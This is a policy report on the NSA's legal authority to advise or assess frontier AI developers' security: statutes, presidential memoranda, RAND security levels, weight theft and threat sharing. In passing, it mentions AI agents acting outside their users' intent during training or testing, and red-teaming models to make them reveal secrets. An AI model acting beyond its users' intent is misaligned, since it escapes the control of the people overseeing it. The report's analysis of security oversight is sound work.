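# Can the NSA Assess the Security of Frontier AI Developers? The AI Security Center and the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center

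## The two NSA centers and the difference between advice and assessment

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US electronic spy agency and part of the Defense Department. It has two missions. The first is signals intelligence, which means collecting foreign communications and other electronic signals and reporting what they reveal to policymakers and the military. The second is cybersecurity. The NSA says this work centers on threats to national security systems, with particular attention to the defense industrial base and the security of weapons. A national security system is an information system run by the government, or by a contractor on its behalf, and used for intelligence, military or classified work. The defense industrial base is the companies that supply the US military, including subcontractors.

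Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. They sell mostly to the public and ordinary businesses, which makes them an awkward fit for the NSA's work. But foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal their models, and the NSA's job includes knowing how such services operate.

The NSA works with companies on security through the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center and the AI Security Center within it. Both can advise a developer, which means giving it information or recommendations that it is free to ignore. Assessing a developer means examining its actual systems against a stated standard, reaching a finding, and reporting that finding to someone besides the developer. Good advice to a developer is not evidence that anyone has assessed it.

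### Why the NSA works with companies

The NSA says it works with vendors because the government increasingly relies on commercial products to protect classified and sensitive information, and it wants vendors to build its security requirements into these products during development. Companies also notice attacks that the agency would miss. A firm that runs email or cloud services sees an intruder's traces on its own machines, while the NSA may know from foreign intelligence who the intruder is and what he wants.

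The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center exists to combine those two kinds of knowledge in an unclassified setting. Its staff trade threat information with companies, write advisories, and help military contractors directly when someone threatens their networks. The NSA and the Department of Homeland Security also lead the Enduring Security Framework, a forum of officials and companies whose publications include an assessment of threats to 5G phone networks. A later NSA list of the center's services includes free ones for any company that has a Defense Department contract or access to the department's non-public information.

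The center's stated vision is to use industry partnerships to counter foreign cyber threats to national security systems, the Defense Department and the defense industrial base. A software company takes part because its products or data help protect those three. The company's own security is a means to that end, and the same is true for an AI developer that works with the center.

### The AI Security Center and its two names

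On 28 September 2023 General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA and head of US Cyber Command, announced at the National Press Club in Washington that the agency was creating an AI Security Center to bring together its scattered work on AI security. A study the agency had just finished led to the decision. According to Matishak, in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*, the study found a "clear need" to focus on the subject. Breaking Defense gave the reason for the center as adversaries moving quickly to exploit weaknesses in American and allied AI systems, but in Matishak's fuller quotation Nakasone was predicting that adversaries "will begin to explore and exploit" those weaknesses.

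Nakasone himself gave the warning about theft and sabotage, and none of the accounts attributes it to the study. *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023), the Defense Department's report of the event, quotes him as saying that adversaries who had stolen intellectual property for decades would try to exploit American advances in AI and "corrupt our application of it". He described AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". An attacker can make a model learn the wrong thing by adding false material to its training data, or reveal the wrong thing by getting it to disclose secrets. Nakasone's definition also included theft of the system itself. He placed the AI Security Center in the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center because, as Breaking Defense quotes him, AI security "is principally a cybersecurity responsibility".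 He did not say who would lead the new center or how large it would be.

According to his statement of purpose, the center would draw on foreign intelligence and contribute to "best practices, guidelines, principles, evaluation methodology and risk frameworks". The end goal was for the defense industrial base and the operators of national security systems to develop and adopt AI securely. He did not list AI developers as a separate category. A developer with a Pentagon contract falls within the defense industrial base because it is a supplier, however powerful its models are. The item closest to assessment is "evaluation methodology", but the center could contribute to a methodology without evaluating any developer itself.

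Other statements describe a broader role. Nakasone also said that the center would help industry understand and fight threats to its intellectual property, which would cover a developer worried about the theft of a model. The center's page on the NSA site says its goal is to defend "the Nation's AI" through collaboration with industry, academia and other parts of government. That phrase could include every American AI company, but the work it describes is also collaborative, and neither statement mentions inspections or findings. Congress has since written the center into law.

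The center has officially been called the Super Intelligence Security Center since October 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order requires every executive agency to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead on websites and in all documents except statutes. The site menu on an NSA release of 1 October 2026 still lists the Artificial Intelligence Security Center, while a release of 20 October 2026 uses the new name in its text and menu.

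The later release does not explain the change, but the order supplies an obvious reason. The same release gives CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, a matching new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order defines Super Intelligence by pointing to the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, as Giella notes, and Dickey writes in *AI by any other name* that legal definitions stay as they were for now. The new name therefore gives the AI Security Center no new power over developers. That autumn, a reorganization of the whole agency had left the Collaboration Center's future place unclear, as Matishak reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (2026).

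### What a developer has to protect, and from whom

A trained AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the nonprofit research organization RAND on which much later work builds, starts with the weights because running a stolen model costs far less than training one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and a rival who wanted to reproduce either would also need the data and the know-how. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture, which may be possible to work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run it. RAND estimated the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model in the hundreds of millions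 of dollars, so stealing the weights still saves at least as much money.

The theft of a model can do more than financial harm. *AI Security Priorities* points out that many of the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests are in or near its weights. A thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted copy. A rival government that stole a model could eliminate years of American technological lead. The developer also cannot recall a model once it is stolen. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

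Frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes them harder to steal unnoticed than a short document. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme that exploits this size and aims to lengthen the time a thief needs to copy the weights covertly from minutes or hours to days or years. But the developer cannot simply lock the model in an isolated room, because paying customers expect to reach it online at any hour. Security therefore depends heavily on the data centers where the models run. In *Security*, a talk that the research organization FAR.AI published, the speaker said that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own laptops, but that developers will probably come to keep them only in data centers.

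Training methods are harder to guard than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a stolen technique can be worth a great deal of hardware. A technique may also be simple enough to explain in one sentence. Besides being recorded in code and chat messages, it is known to researchers, who can disclose it in a conference talk or over dinner. Experts consulted for the study rated human spying and careless staff as highly feasible routes for attackers at every skill level.

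The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to nation-state hacking or spying operations, which have a government's money, people and patience behind them. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, counts 38 distinct ways to get at the weights. The gap between weak and strong attackers may also be narrowing. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly empower adversaries with fewer resources.

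### RAND's five security levels

To say how safe a set of weights is, one has to say from whom. RAND's study sorts attackers into five classes of capacity and defines five security levels (SL) to match. In short form, a system at each level can probably hold off the following:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** most professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort or no particular target.
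- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- **SL4:** most standard operations by the world's leading hacking institutions.
- **SL5:** most of the operations to which the very best of those institutions give top priority. Here RAND's definition asks only that the claim be plausible.

RAND based these levels on structured expert opinion. It interviewed 32 people, including six government specialists in information security and eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies. It then asked experts how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, and took a rough average of their answers. For a few advanced methods that some governments use, it relied on the statements of several experts because the evidence was not public. This matters for the NSA because judging whether a company has reached SL4 or SL5 requires knowing what the best state hackers can do, and some of that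 knowledge is secret.

At least one developer has written RAND's levels into its safety framework, which sets out the precautions it intends to take as its models become more capable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the wording, security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2", and criticizes the qualifier as vague. The developer says it means RAND's goals and principles, not the concrete measures in RAND's benchmarks. It settles for SL2 for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks. It grants that well-resourced states might want such models, but judges that more security would hold back innovation too much. It recommends SL4 for models that can automate AI research, but says that the whole field has to take this on. An outsider can learn from such a framework what level the company is aiming for, but only an examination of the company's systems could show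 whether it has reached that level.

RAND's framework has grown since 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add five "insight security levels" for training methods, which build on the original levels without replacing them. They think most frontier developers may already do much of what the two lowest levels require. The top two call for isolated, shielded facilities, vetting of staff to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel. Developers may be unable to do some of this without the government's help.

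The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins to turn RAND's top security level into requirements for AI data centers. Its reference list includes two NSA documents. One is a specification for rooms that block radio signals, and the other is a 1992 set of laboratory tests for faint emissions from equipment that can leak the data inside it. The NSA has written physical security standards like these for decades to protect the government's own secrets.

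### From sharing information to assessing

An agency such as the NSA can involve itself in a company's security to four different degrees.

| Step | What the agency does | What it produces | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Passes on what it knows about attackers | A warning, or technical traces by which to recognize an intruder | The company, or a circle of trusted companies |
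| Giving guidance | Recommends practices to many organizations at once | A document | Usually everyone |
| Testing on request | Probes a company's systems with its permission | A list of weaknesses and suggested repairs | The company |
| Assessing | Examines a company's systems against a stated standard | A finding that the company meets the standard or falls short | The company and someone else, such as a customer or a regulator |

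Only the last is an assessment; the other three are forms of advice. The NSA can give a company an excellent warning and still not know what the company did with it. Guidance gives the NSA even less information about any one company. In its release of 20 October, for instance, the NSA announced ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their users' intent while a developer is training or testing them. The issuing agencies "strongly encourage" organizations to adopt the practices, but a developer may read the document and change nothing.

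Testing on request comes much closer to assessment, since someone actually tries to break in. The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center offers contractors automated attack tests on their internal networks, with advice on fixing the weaknesses found. These tests fall short of an assessment partly because they lack a standard. A reader can't tell from a list of twelve weaknesses whether the network is secure enough, or which attackers it could withstand. And if only the company sees the list, no customer or official can rely on it.

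The NSA does oversee evaluations of commercial products for use in national security systems, through the National Information Assurance Partnership. These evaluations cover products the government wants to buy, and a good result for a firewall provides little evidence about the security of the company that makes it. Similarly, even a thorough test of what an AI model can do does not measure how well its developer protects the model's weights.

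An assessment of a frontier AI developer might use SL3 as its standard. The examiners would find out which employees and programs can read the weights, and how the company would detect an insider copying them. They would also have a red team, specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission to see whether a real attacker would succeed, try to steal the weights. The examiners would then tell the Defense Department, or whoever had requested the assessment, whether the company had reached SL3, and the company could not withhold a bad result.

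## What the law allows the NSA to do

The statutes and presidential memoranda that set out the NSA's work on AI security do not require it to assess the security of a frontier AI developer. They differ in what they allow the NSA to do and to whose systems. Under some, it writes guidance for anyone to read. One allows it to work with companies that agree, and another allows it to examine systems after merely notifying the owner, but only if the owner is a government agency.

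Congress can pass laws that bind companies, but these two statutes give tasks to the NSA director and none to developers. A presidential memorandum directs the executive branch and does not by itself require a private company to give anyone access.

### Section 6504: guidance and promotion

Congress gave the AI Security Center a basis in law in December 2024, when the center was more than a year old. Section 6504 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, the annual law that sets defense policy, required the NSA director to establish the center within 90 days as part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the text in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*. The section is less than a page long and gives the center three functions.

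The center develops guidance "to prevent or mitigate counter-artificial intelligence techniques". It promotes secure AI adoption among managers of national security systems and in the defense industrial base. It also performs "such other functions as the Director considers appropriate".

The statute defines counter-artificial intelligence as techniques for extracting information about an AI system's behavior or characteristics, or for learning how to manipulate it, in order to undermine its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Distillation fits this definition fairly well. A rival sends a model many questions and trains a second model on the answers, which copies the first model's abilities without stealing its weights. Copying the weights from a server fits less well, because the thief doesn't need to learn anything about how the model behaves. One could argue that the weights are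 a characteristic of the system, but Congress made that argument unnecessary a year later by adding a separate function covering theft.

The promotion function is narrow because the statute refers to the "adoption" of AI, which is what a shipbuilder does when it buys an AI tool. A developer with a Pentagon contract belongs to the defense industrial base, but its main security problem comes from making AI. Advice on adopting AI safely would therefore help the developer's customers more than the developer.

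The NSA can write guidance on counter-AI techniques and promote good security habits at conferences without learning anything about a particular company or seeing a frontier lab's servers.

Congress also allowed the director to close the center from December 2027, three years after the law took effect. At least six months before closing it, the director must send the congressional intelligence committees a report explaining the reasons, including how effective the center has been and how else its resources could be used. Any assessment program that relied on section 6504 alone would therefore depend on an office that a later director could close.

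### The test bed Congress left out

An earlier Senate text would have had the center run a test bed where researchers could work on companies' proprietary models, "with the consent of the vendors of the models". AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024) preserves this version, from June 2024. The test bed would have been a secure computing environment for experiments on AI security, available to academic and private researchers at a subsidized price and to other federal agencies at cost.

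The Senate drafters again required vendors' consent when they told the director to set up mechanisms, possibly including "contractual incentives", to give independent researchers access to proprietary models. The access would cover only models that vendors had volunteered for testing. The NSA could stop researchers from publishing classified information and the vendors' proprietary information, but nothing else.

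The enacted section omits the test bed and the Senate's instruction that the center coordinate with the AI Safety Institute, the part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that later became CAISI. These omissions removed a way for the NSA to gain detailed knowledge of commercial models. But even the Senate's version would not have produced an assessment of a developer in the sense used here. Researchers would have studied a copy of a model in the government's environment, and the security of that environment is little evidence of how secure the company's own data centers are.

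### Section 6601: guidance against theft by other states

The defense act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), the act amended section 6504 to give the AI Security Center the job of developing security guidance against "technology theft by nation-state adversaries". This is the closest Congress has come to addressing the problem that RAND's security levels address.

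The guidance has three required parts. First, the director must identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI technologies, with a focus on cybersecurity and on whatever makes AI unusually hard to protect from theft or sabotage by states. Second, the director must identify the parts of the supply chain or of model development that would help another state advance in AI if it obtained them, or would let it compromise AI systems. That wording is broad enough to include training methods as well as weights. Third, the guidance must include strategies for protecting AI technologies, detecting attacks on them and recovering afterward.

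"Identify vulnerabilities" is stronger than "promote", but it applies to a class of technologies, not to a particular developer's network, and the statute gives the NSA no means of access to a company that objects. The director "may collaborate, on a voluntary basis" with other agencies, researchers and private companies, and may provide computing resources for that work. If every developer declined, the NSA would still have to write the guidance, using intelligence reports, public research and its experience with other kinds of secrets, but the guidance would probably be worse without the developers' help.

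The NSA could still learn a great deal from voluntary collaboration. Suppose a developer showed the agency how its engineers access model weights, and the agency spotted a way for an insider to copy them. The developer could fix the fault, and the NSA could warn other companies about it in general terms. Nobody would have decided whether the developer was secure enough, and section 6601 does not direct anyone to do so.

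The guidance could also serve as the standard for an assessment, but Congress did not require it to be written so that an examiner could check a company against it. If the guidance required two people to approve every export of weights and a log of each approval, an outsider could see whether a company complied. A recommendation to use strong access controls is so general that a company could hardly fail to meet it.

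H.R. 3919, a House bill in the same Congress, would have had the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending advanced AI against theft. The playbook would have covered much the same subject as the guidance that Congress enacted, and companies would likewise have been free to ignore it. For developers, the two differ mostly in what the NSA would include.

It is unclear whether the NSA has issued the guidance. Congress told the director to publish it but set no deadline, and the director may share it with whichever agencies, researchers and companies he considers appropriate, "at unclassified or classified levels". Giving a classified document to cleared staff at a few companies would satisfy the law, so the lack of a public version would not prove that the NSA had failed to write one. The ten practices on AI agents that the agency announced in October 2026 do not show that it has issued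 the guidance, because they do not cover theft by other states.

### NSPM-11: partnerships with willing companies

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Most of it concerns how the military and the intelligence agencies can buy and use AI faster. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes its purpose in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* as managing the government's dependence on AI that private companies build and own. One paragraph, section 4(c), addresses the security of those companies.

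It gives the job to four officials: the secretaries of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary) and energy, the director of national intelligence, and the NSA director, "through the AI Security Center". Within 120 days, which meant by 3 October 2026, they had to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI, including against malicious distillation. The partnerships may include:

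- sharing threat intelligence
- joint AI red-team exercises
- help with vetting personnel
- joint security research that companies cannot undertake alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centers
- technical support like that which the government gives to defense contractors.

The president thus ordered the agencies to seek partners but left companies free to refuse. The agencies can also choose what a partnership covers, because the paragraph lists only what partnerships "may include". An agreement would satisfy the paragraph whether the NSA only sent a company occasional warnings or had its specialists spend months trying to break into the company's data centers.

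The red-team exercises come closest to assessment, but "AI red-team" can mean two different things. AI developers often use it for attempts to make a model misbehave, such as by getting it to reveal secrets or help with a cyberattack. In network security, a red team breaks into the organization itself. The memorandum defines terms such as "AI security" and "controllability" but not "AI red-team". The difference matters because sending a chatbot hostile requests could reveal a lot about the chatbot without showing who can copy its weights. The list also mentions data centers, which suggests that the president did not mean to exclude tests that involve breaking into the organization.

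Even a serious attempt to steal the weights would be only part of an assessment. The exercises are "joint", so the company takes part in them, presumably sees the results, and can fix what they reveal. The paragraph doesn't set a standard for measuring the company or require the agencies to report to anyone outside the partnership. A company and the NSA could agree to a standard and to outside reporting.

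Help with vetting might matter more to developers than it appears to. A company can check a job applicant's references and criminal record, but it cannot search government files to see whether he has met a foreign intelligence officer. RAND's highest levels for protecting training methods call for this kind of vetting. The memorandum again provides for assistance, but it does not say that the NSA will decide whom a developer may hire, nor does it specify how much the NSA would tell the developer about an applicant.

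A company that sells to the military may feel less free to refuse than the word "willing" implies. In NSPM-11, the president also tells officials to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Those policies include rigorous security testing of AI systems in national security use. Turning down a partnership under section 4(c) would not in itself violate them, and officials may grant waivers of up to a year where they need a company. The government also depends on the leading developers. Nguyen writes that the United States "cannot easily walk away from" a technology it cannot replicate, which gives those developers some room to say no.

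NSPM-11 also orders work that looks much more like groundwork for assessment. By the same date, the NSA director and other officials had to draft baseline AI security practices and methods for testing AI, including "conformity verification", which means checking whether a system meets its requirements. Together, these would supply a standard and a way to apply it. But the White House ordered the baseline practices for the "national security enterprise", which it defines as the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that develop or use national security systems. The testing methods are for national security AI. A developer could adopt the practices for its own data centers, and the Pentagon might write them into a contract, but the memorandum does not extend them to a company's commercial business.

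### What came of the partnerships

It is unclear whether the officials met the October deadline. Section 4(c) directs them to develop partnerships but does not require them to announce or report any. By contrast, they had to submit the baseline practices and testing methods to named White House officials for review before publication. Companies may also prefer not to publicize work with a spy agency, particularly if they have many customers abroad. The absence of a public list of partners therefore does not show whether any partnerships exist.

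Public statements from around that time concern related work. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 27 August that the NSA was taking a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing models, but that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating. The program, which operates under Executive Order 14409, tests what models can do. Joining it does not commit a developer to a partnership on the security of its data centers.

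*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported on 5 October, two days after the deadline, that the government's latest AI security project did not include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps companies defend themselves. Section 4(c) also leaves that agency out. The task force may be a separate effort, though, and its difficulties are weak evidence about the partnerships.

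### NSPM-12: examining the government's own systems

The NSA's position is very different when the system is the government's own. On 12 June 2026, a week after NSPM-11, the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which replaced a 1990 directive and a 2022 memorandum on the security of national security systems. It confirms the NSA director as National Manager, the technical authority for the security of those systems.

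The National Manager shall examine national security systems and "evaluate their vulnerability to foreign interception and exploitation". But the NSA may not examine or monitor a system without "advising the CIO [chief information officer] of the agency that owns or operates" it. "Advising" here means informing, and the memorandum does not give the CIO a right to refuse the examination.

The law also provides for the other parts of an assessment. The government uses NIST rules as its minimum standard, which the Committee on National Security Systems can adapt or add to. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee, whose members represent the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the White House budget office and the NSA. The National Manager assesses the security of national security systems across the government on the committee's behalf, so the finding goes to someone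 besides the agency that runs the system. He also operates a technical center "to evaluate and certify" the security of these systems.

If the National Manager knows or reasonably suspects that a threat puts national security systems at substantial risk, he may issue an emergency directive telling the head of an agency to take any lawful action to protect a system. The committee can also issue directives, and agencies must comply. The memorandum has the committee review the National Manager's standing orders, known as binding operational directives, and adopt the ones worth keeping, after which he must rescind them. This requirement does not apply to his emergency directives.

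The NSA exercises these powers through government agencies, even when a private company operates the system. The emergency power expressly covers systems that "another entity" uses or operates on an agency's behalf, but the directive goes to the head of the agency. The National Manager also requests information from agency heads. A developer that runs a classified system for the military would therefore normally deal with the Defense Department under its contract, and with the NSA only indirectly.

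NSPM-12 lets the National Manager work with private companies and academics, but only to carry out the responsibilities it gives him, which concern national security systems. Its rules for cloud companies are mild. The committee is to ask those approved to host national security systems for recommended settings that agencies can use to secure their data, and then decide whether to pass the recommendations on to the National Manager.

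### One developer, three systems

A hypothetical but realistic developer illustrates how the legal texts apply together. It trains its next model on a cluster of chips in its own data center, which holds no government data. It sells online access to its current model to anyone who pays, including banks and students. The Defense Department has a copy of the current model on a classified network that a contractor runs for the department.

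| System | What the NSA may do | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Write guidance on theft; under NSPM-11, run exercises and help with vetting and data center security | The developer's, for anything beyond guidance |
| Commercial service | Write guidance on counter-AI techniques; promote safe use among military contractors; under NSPM-11, help against distillation | The developer's, for any work on the service itself |
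| Classified copy | Under NSPM-12, examine the system, evaluate its weaknesses and report to the committee | Nobody's, but the NSA has to inform the department's CIO |

Section 6601 is aimed most directly at the training cluster, because another state that got into it could take an unreleased model and the methods behind it. The NSA also has the least power there. No military or intelligence agency uses the cluster, so it is not a national security system, and the developer can refuse access to the AI Security Center. A defense contract with the company does not change the cluster's status.

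It is a little harder to say whether the commercial service is a national security system. The whole service would not become one because a Pentagon clerk used an ordinary account to edit a memo. But White House memorandum NSPM-12 takes its definition from three passages of federal law, and one of them covers systems that a contractor operates for the Defense Department if a breach could have a "debilitating impact" on the department's mission. A separate version that the developer ran for military planners might qualify even if everything in it were unclassified. The public version, running on other machines for other customers, would still not qualify.

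The NSA has the most authority over the copy of a model on a classified network. It can look for weaknesses there without asking the developer, and it can tell the committee what it finds. It needs an invitation to see the other copies, which are probably less well protected. Because the commercial service uses the same weights, a foreign intelligence service could still steal the model from the developer's commercial data center even if the NSA found the classified network well secured.

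NSPM-12 gives authority over national security systems but not over everything that goes into them, so it does not extend to the developer of a model used on a classified network. There is a decent argument that the NSA should examine the model's origins too. Its job is to evaluate how foreign powers might exploit the network, and someone who tampered with the training data could plant a weakness that would enter the classified network with the model. An examination of the network alone would miss that part of the risk. The National Manager could ask the Defense Department what it knows about the developer's security, and the department could ask the developer. Whether the developer had to answer, or to let anyone check the answer, would depend on the contract.

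### Could "such other functions" carry an assessment?

The open-ended function in section 6504 is the most promising basis for the NSA to do more. The AGORA text sets no explicit limit on it except the director's judgment. If a developer asked the AI Security Center to assess whether it had reached SL3, and agreed that the Defense Department should see the result, the director could decide that this was an appropriate function, and nothing in the section forbids it.

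NSPM-11 gives this reading some support. Congress did not name vetting personnel, testing companies' defenses or improving data centers among the functions, but the president still wanted the NSA to pursue partnerships of this type through the center. The support is limited because three other officials share the task, and some of the work may rest on their authority.

A more cautious lawyer would object that courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, which here concern guidance and promotion. Trying to break into a willing company to write better guidance would easily fit with those items. Issuing a verdict on the company for the benefit of its customers is further from them, and closer to what a regulator or certification body does. Congress did not use the words "evaluate" or "certify" in the section, although the NSA was doing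 both long before the section existed.

Congress may have added theft guidance in the later 2025 amendment to make sure that the NSA did the work, since a listed function is a duty, while the catch-all only gives the director permission. The addition could also mean that the director previously had no power to write such guidance. The first explanation seems better, because the NSA was publishing guidance about AI security well before the amendment, and it would be strange if it had not been allowed to advise on theft.

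The phrase probably covers an assessment that the developer has agreed to, but it cannot cover a compulsory one. The clause determines which tasks the director may give to an office of the NSA, and it puts no obligation on anyone outside the agency. Section 6504 gives the NSA no power to demand documents or enter premises, and it sets no penalty for refusing. If a developer consented, the written agreement would set most of the terms that matter, including which systems the examiners could see and who would receive an unfavorable finding.

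### The intelligence bills for fiscal 2027

Both chambers of Congress have been working on bills that would expand the center's functions. Section 704 of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), or S. 4615, would bring back the test bed that Congress left out in 2024. Much of the wording is the same, including the subsidy for researchers and the "consent of the vendors". The bill adds "pre-deployment testing", which would let researchers study a model before the company released it.

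To encourage companies to lend their models for testing, the director would have to share guidance with them that drew on the tests. The guidance would "inform voluntary vendor actions" to reduce security threats to the vendors' models, or to stop foreign actors from using the models for hacking, weapons design or surveillance. Because these actions would be voluntary, a vendor could still release a model after researchers found a serious weakness in it.

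Section 704 also has two drafting faults. It would insert the test bed as the center's third function and renumber the existing third function as the fourth. The drafters seem to have worked from the law as Congress passed it in 2024, but since December 2025 the third function has been the guidance on theft, and there is already a fourth. They also tell the director to draw on computing resources from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Congress could easily correct both faults before passing the bill.

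Another part of S. 4615, section 701, would bring the NSA closer to judging developers. The AI Security Center would run a three-year pilot program to share intelligence on threats, including attempts to steal or sabotage models, with AI developers and operators that supply AI to the military or the intelligence agencies. In choosing participants, the director could consider their "cybersecurity and information security maturity". To apply that criterion seriously, the NSA would have to form a view of how well a developer protects itself, and it could turn away a developer whose security was poor.

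Under section 701 of the Senate bill, taking part would not count as "a certification, endorsement, or regulatory approval", and the sharing arrangements could not set standards or best practices for developing AI. The center would also write rules, with "audit and compliance mechanisms", for how companies handled the intelligence they received. An audit could show that a developer protected that intelligence, but it would not have to cover how the developer protected its own model weights, which might be on different machines.

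The same bill treats the intelligence agencies' own AI more strictly. Section 703 would require a process for tracking every incident that compromised the security of an AI system inside an intelligence agency. The National Manager would help set up that process. S. 4615 would not require a developer to tell the AI Security Center about a break-in at its training cluster.

The House bill is H.R. 9624, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 9 July 2026. When the House Intelligence Committee announced the bill, it said the bill would "codify and expand the role" of the AI Security Center but did not list the functions it would add. The word "codify" is odd because the center has been in statute since 2024. An expanded role could mean another test bed, more intelligence sharing or something closer to inspection. Nothing in the announcement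 suggests that inspection is more likely than the other two.

Both bills have cleared their committees. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* records a vote of 14 to 3 on 20 May 2026 to send the bill to the full Senate, which placed it on its calendar the same day. The legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026) lists the House committee's voice vote of 20 July as the last action on H.R. 9624. It is unclear how far either bill has moved since. CyberScoop's *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence* notes that Congress tends to fold intelligence bills, whole or in part, into the annual defense act. That act often reaches the president only at the end of the year, so the provisions on the AI Security Center could still change in December 2026, or be dropped as the first test bed was.

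## Threat intelligence and published guidance

The Senate bill's pilot program would give AI developers a formal way to exchange intelligence about hackers with the NSA, as other companies have done less formally through the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center since 2020. The NSA needs this exchange because law and policy let it observe little on American networks, and foreign hackers take advantage of that by working from American servers. "We can't see all of the dots," General Nakasone told Congress in March 2021, according to CBS News' *Secretive NSA opens doors to new "collaboration center" as cyberthreats mount*.

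### From a foreign lead to a company's logs

Suppose NSA analysts read a foreign hacking group's messages and learn the internet address of a server the group uses to control computers it has broken into. The address itself may be harmless, but how the analysts got it is secret. "Often, what we know is not as sensitive as how we know it," Rob Joyce, then the agency's cybersecurity director, wrote in the NSA's review of its cybersecurity work in 2022. The analysts therefore remove anything that could point to the source and keep the address, perhaps with a description of the group's habits. This step, called sanitizing, used to take weeks or months. In March 2024, Morgan Adamski, who then ran the Collaboration Center, said her staff could do it within hours, even for Chinese operations against critical infrastructure, MeriTalk reported.

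The center's staff then send the address to analysts at partner companies over unclassified online channels. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a research director at the security company SentinelOne, said in CyberScoop's *‘No guns, no guards, no gates.’ NSA opens up to outsiders* that the NSA's analysts send technical traces of an intruder and ask whether the company is seeing anything. SentinelOne's software runs on its customers' computers, so its researchers can search for machines that have contacted the server, which the NSA is not allowed to do itself. They reply with what they find. If that includes a second server or unfamiliar malware, the NSA can look for it abroad.

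A security or cloud company can also turn the lead into a detection rule and apply it for all its customers. This is why the center concentrates on large technology companies. More than 300,000 firms supply the US military, and Adamski told an industry audience that the NSA could not talk to all of them, MeriTalk reported. An AI developer would use the lead more narrowly, to check whether any machine with access to its model weights had contacted the server.

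Adamski counted it as a success when a company told the NSA that its information was unhelpful and explained what it needed instead. Under older arrangements, she said, the government and industry had sent each other information without context, into "a black hole". The NSA still withholds some information. Adamski told HSToday that it has to share its insights "while protecting its equities", meaning its sources and other interests. Presumably a warning that would expose a valuable source sometimes arrives late or not at all.

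### How much the center shares

According to Adamski, the center began with one partner and had more than 1,000 about four years later, in March 2024. The Record's *NSA touts collaboration wins following year of massive hacks* cites more than 110 partners from the agency's review of 2021, and the NSA counted more than 300 by the end of 2022. Partnerships tripled again in 2023, according to MeriTalk (2023). In September 2024, The Washington Times (2024) still put the number at more than 1,000. The NSA (2021) reported that the center had thousands of exchanges with companies in its first year, and it had more than 10,000 in 2022.

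All these counts come from the NSA, and they mix very different things. According to CyberScoop, most partners in late 2022 were military contractors, and the rest included security companies that monitor networks around the world. An exchange might be anything from a tip that exposes a spy to a question that leads nowhere. The agency also estimated in 2022 that its partners reached a cumulative 2 billion devices. That figure includes every device the partners were in a position to protect, whether or not anyone had tried to attack it.

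A case from the 2022 review is better evidence that sharing works. The center gives contractors a free filter that checks the internet addresses their computers look up. NSA analysts noticed lookups of addresses that were not on any list of malicious sites but followed a pattern typical of malware. They told the company that operates the filter, which found a nation-state attacker's malware on contractors' networks and removed it. In its account, the NSA does not identify the contractors or the state, or say how long the malware had been there, so the attackers may have taken what they wanted before it was removed.

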